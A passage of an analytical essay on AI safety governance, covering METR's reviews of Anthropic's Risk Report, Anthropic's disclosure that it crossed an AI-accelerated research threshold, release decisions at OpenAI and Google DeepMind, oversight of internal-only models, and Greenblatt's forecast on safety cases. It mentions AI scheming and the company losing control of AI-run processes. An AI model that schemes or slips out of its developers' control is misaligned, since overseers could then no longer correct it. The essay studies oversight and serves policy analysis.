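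METR's reviews of the report appeared 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. These terms were stricter than the ones Anthropic's policy promises for mandatory outside reviews of its most capable models, where reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential.

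### The threshold crossed in November

METR examined the pace of research much more closely. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives two ways to cross the research threshold. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

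In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that to cross the threshold, progress must be at least double both the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI and the pace it would now expect without that help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people alone would now manage a fivefold gain a year and AI has raised this to 25-fold. That is double the pace, because it fits two fivefold gains into one year. But if people had once sustained a ninefold gain a year, the threshold would be 81-fold, and Anthropic wouldn't have crossed it. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress may continue at a steady rate if AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere.

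In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated from its figures a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

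In its broader investigation, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Because that range extends well to either side of the threshold of two, measurement can't show whether a company has crossed it. Outsiders are even less able to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

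Anthropic then decided that it had met the threshold. It disclosed this on 10 November in a filing for its stock market flotation, and Zinner found no separate announcement. In the filing, Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before the filing, it had published the system card for Mythos 5.2, where it said it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

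Using forecasts makes sense, because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research that caused it is already over. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. But the basis for the decision is hard to check, because Anthropic doesn't name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

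Under the 2025 policy, crossing a research threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case about misaligned goals. The 2026 policy instead lists plans, such as ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical AI development for AI systems to search. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of a report if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. It isn't clear whether this duty has begun, because Anthropic says it has met the threshold but doesn't think its newest released model has. The company says it is still evaluating the implications.

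Anthropic went public nine days after the filing, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, released a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Delaying an important model would now also cost public shareholders money, and the executives who would have to order the delay answer to a board that those shareholders will watch closely.

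### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can overrule the group. Buhl and colleagues' strongest recommendation would have let a review team block a model.

Google DeepMind uses the safety case only to supplement a wider risk assessment, so an unfavourable safety case could count against a release without determining the decision.

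No framework that Stelling and colleagues rated in December 2025 set a full numerical limit on risk, so little commits these decision-makers to a particular answer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since changed their frameworks, but neither added such a limit. Senior people at all three companies can approve a model based on a weak argument without breaking a rule that an outsider could identify.

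### Use inside the company

A release decision comes too late for some of the risks that Anthropic now considers most important. Anthropic argues in its August report that its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment when customers use them than when its own staff do. A model used for internal research may have access to code, training data and the systems that will produce its successors.

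One of the most capable models in that report, which Anthropic calls Model 2, was for internal use only, so a safety case written for release would not have covered it. Axios describes the model as apparently more powerful than the best Mythos model and says Anthropic had no plans to release it.

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reports must also cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that it poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic decides this between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next report must also explain how Anthropic decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

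These duties all concern what Anthropic publishes after the decision. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments, and the August report has a section on reviewing models before internal use. Neither document gives anyone outside the company a role at that stage. The public learns about a model only once staff have been working with it, and only if Anthropic judges it risky enough to report.

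Google DeepMind's framework also requires a safety case for some internal uses, though its safety case on scheming had no clear role in any decision. Anthropic warned in its filing that, as Claude takes over more of the company's work, the company could lose track of processes that people may then find hard to understand or control. If that happens, an accurate safety case for internal use will become more necessary and harder for staff to write.

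### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, considered a scenario in which AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within about four years. He put the chance at less than 20% that companies would, before deploying it, make high-assurance safety cases, meaning auditable arguments that a system poses minimal existential risk. He also thought companies were unlikely to pause without outside pressure.

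He saw two main obstacles. Such a safety case would require security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the model, which he thought no company could achieve in time without crippling its productivity. It would also have to rule out scheming, and he didn't think known methods could provide enough evidence. He complained that many people in AI safety acted as though companies were going to make these cases.

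It is too early to judge the forecast because nobody has released a system that clearly meets his description. Anthropic said in November that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing all of its researchers. The timing condition now looks more likely to hold than it did. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, well below METR's estimate.

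Greenblatt has mostly proved right on the substance. Anthropic has produced the most detailed arguments of any developer, and their conclusions use terms such as "low" and "somewhat likely". For the research threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute, while Greenblatt thought the fifth would be necessary. Anthropic has also withdrawn its general promise to wait until it can make an adequate argument. It said its competitors might not wait, which is the reason Greenblatt would have predicted.

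According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, he also thought that less demanding safety cases would influence companies but that the effects would be relatively small, especially at less responsible ones. The release of Opus 4 is some evidence against this. Millions of conversations now pass through classifiers because a modest argument about weapons fell short. But in that case Anthropic had a fairly clear threshold and had already built most of the remedy, and it had neither for misalignment.
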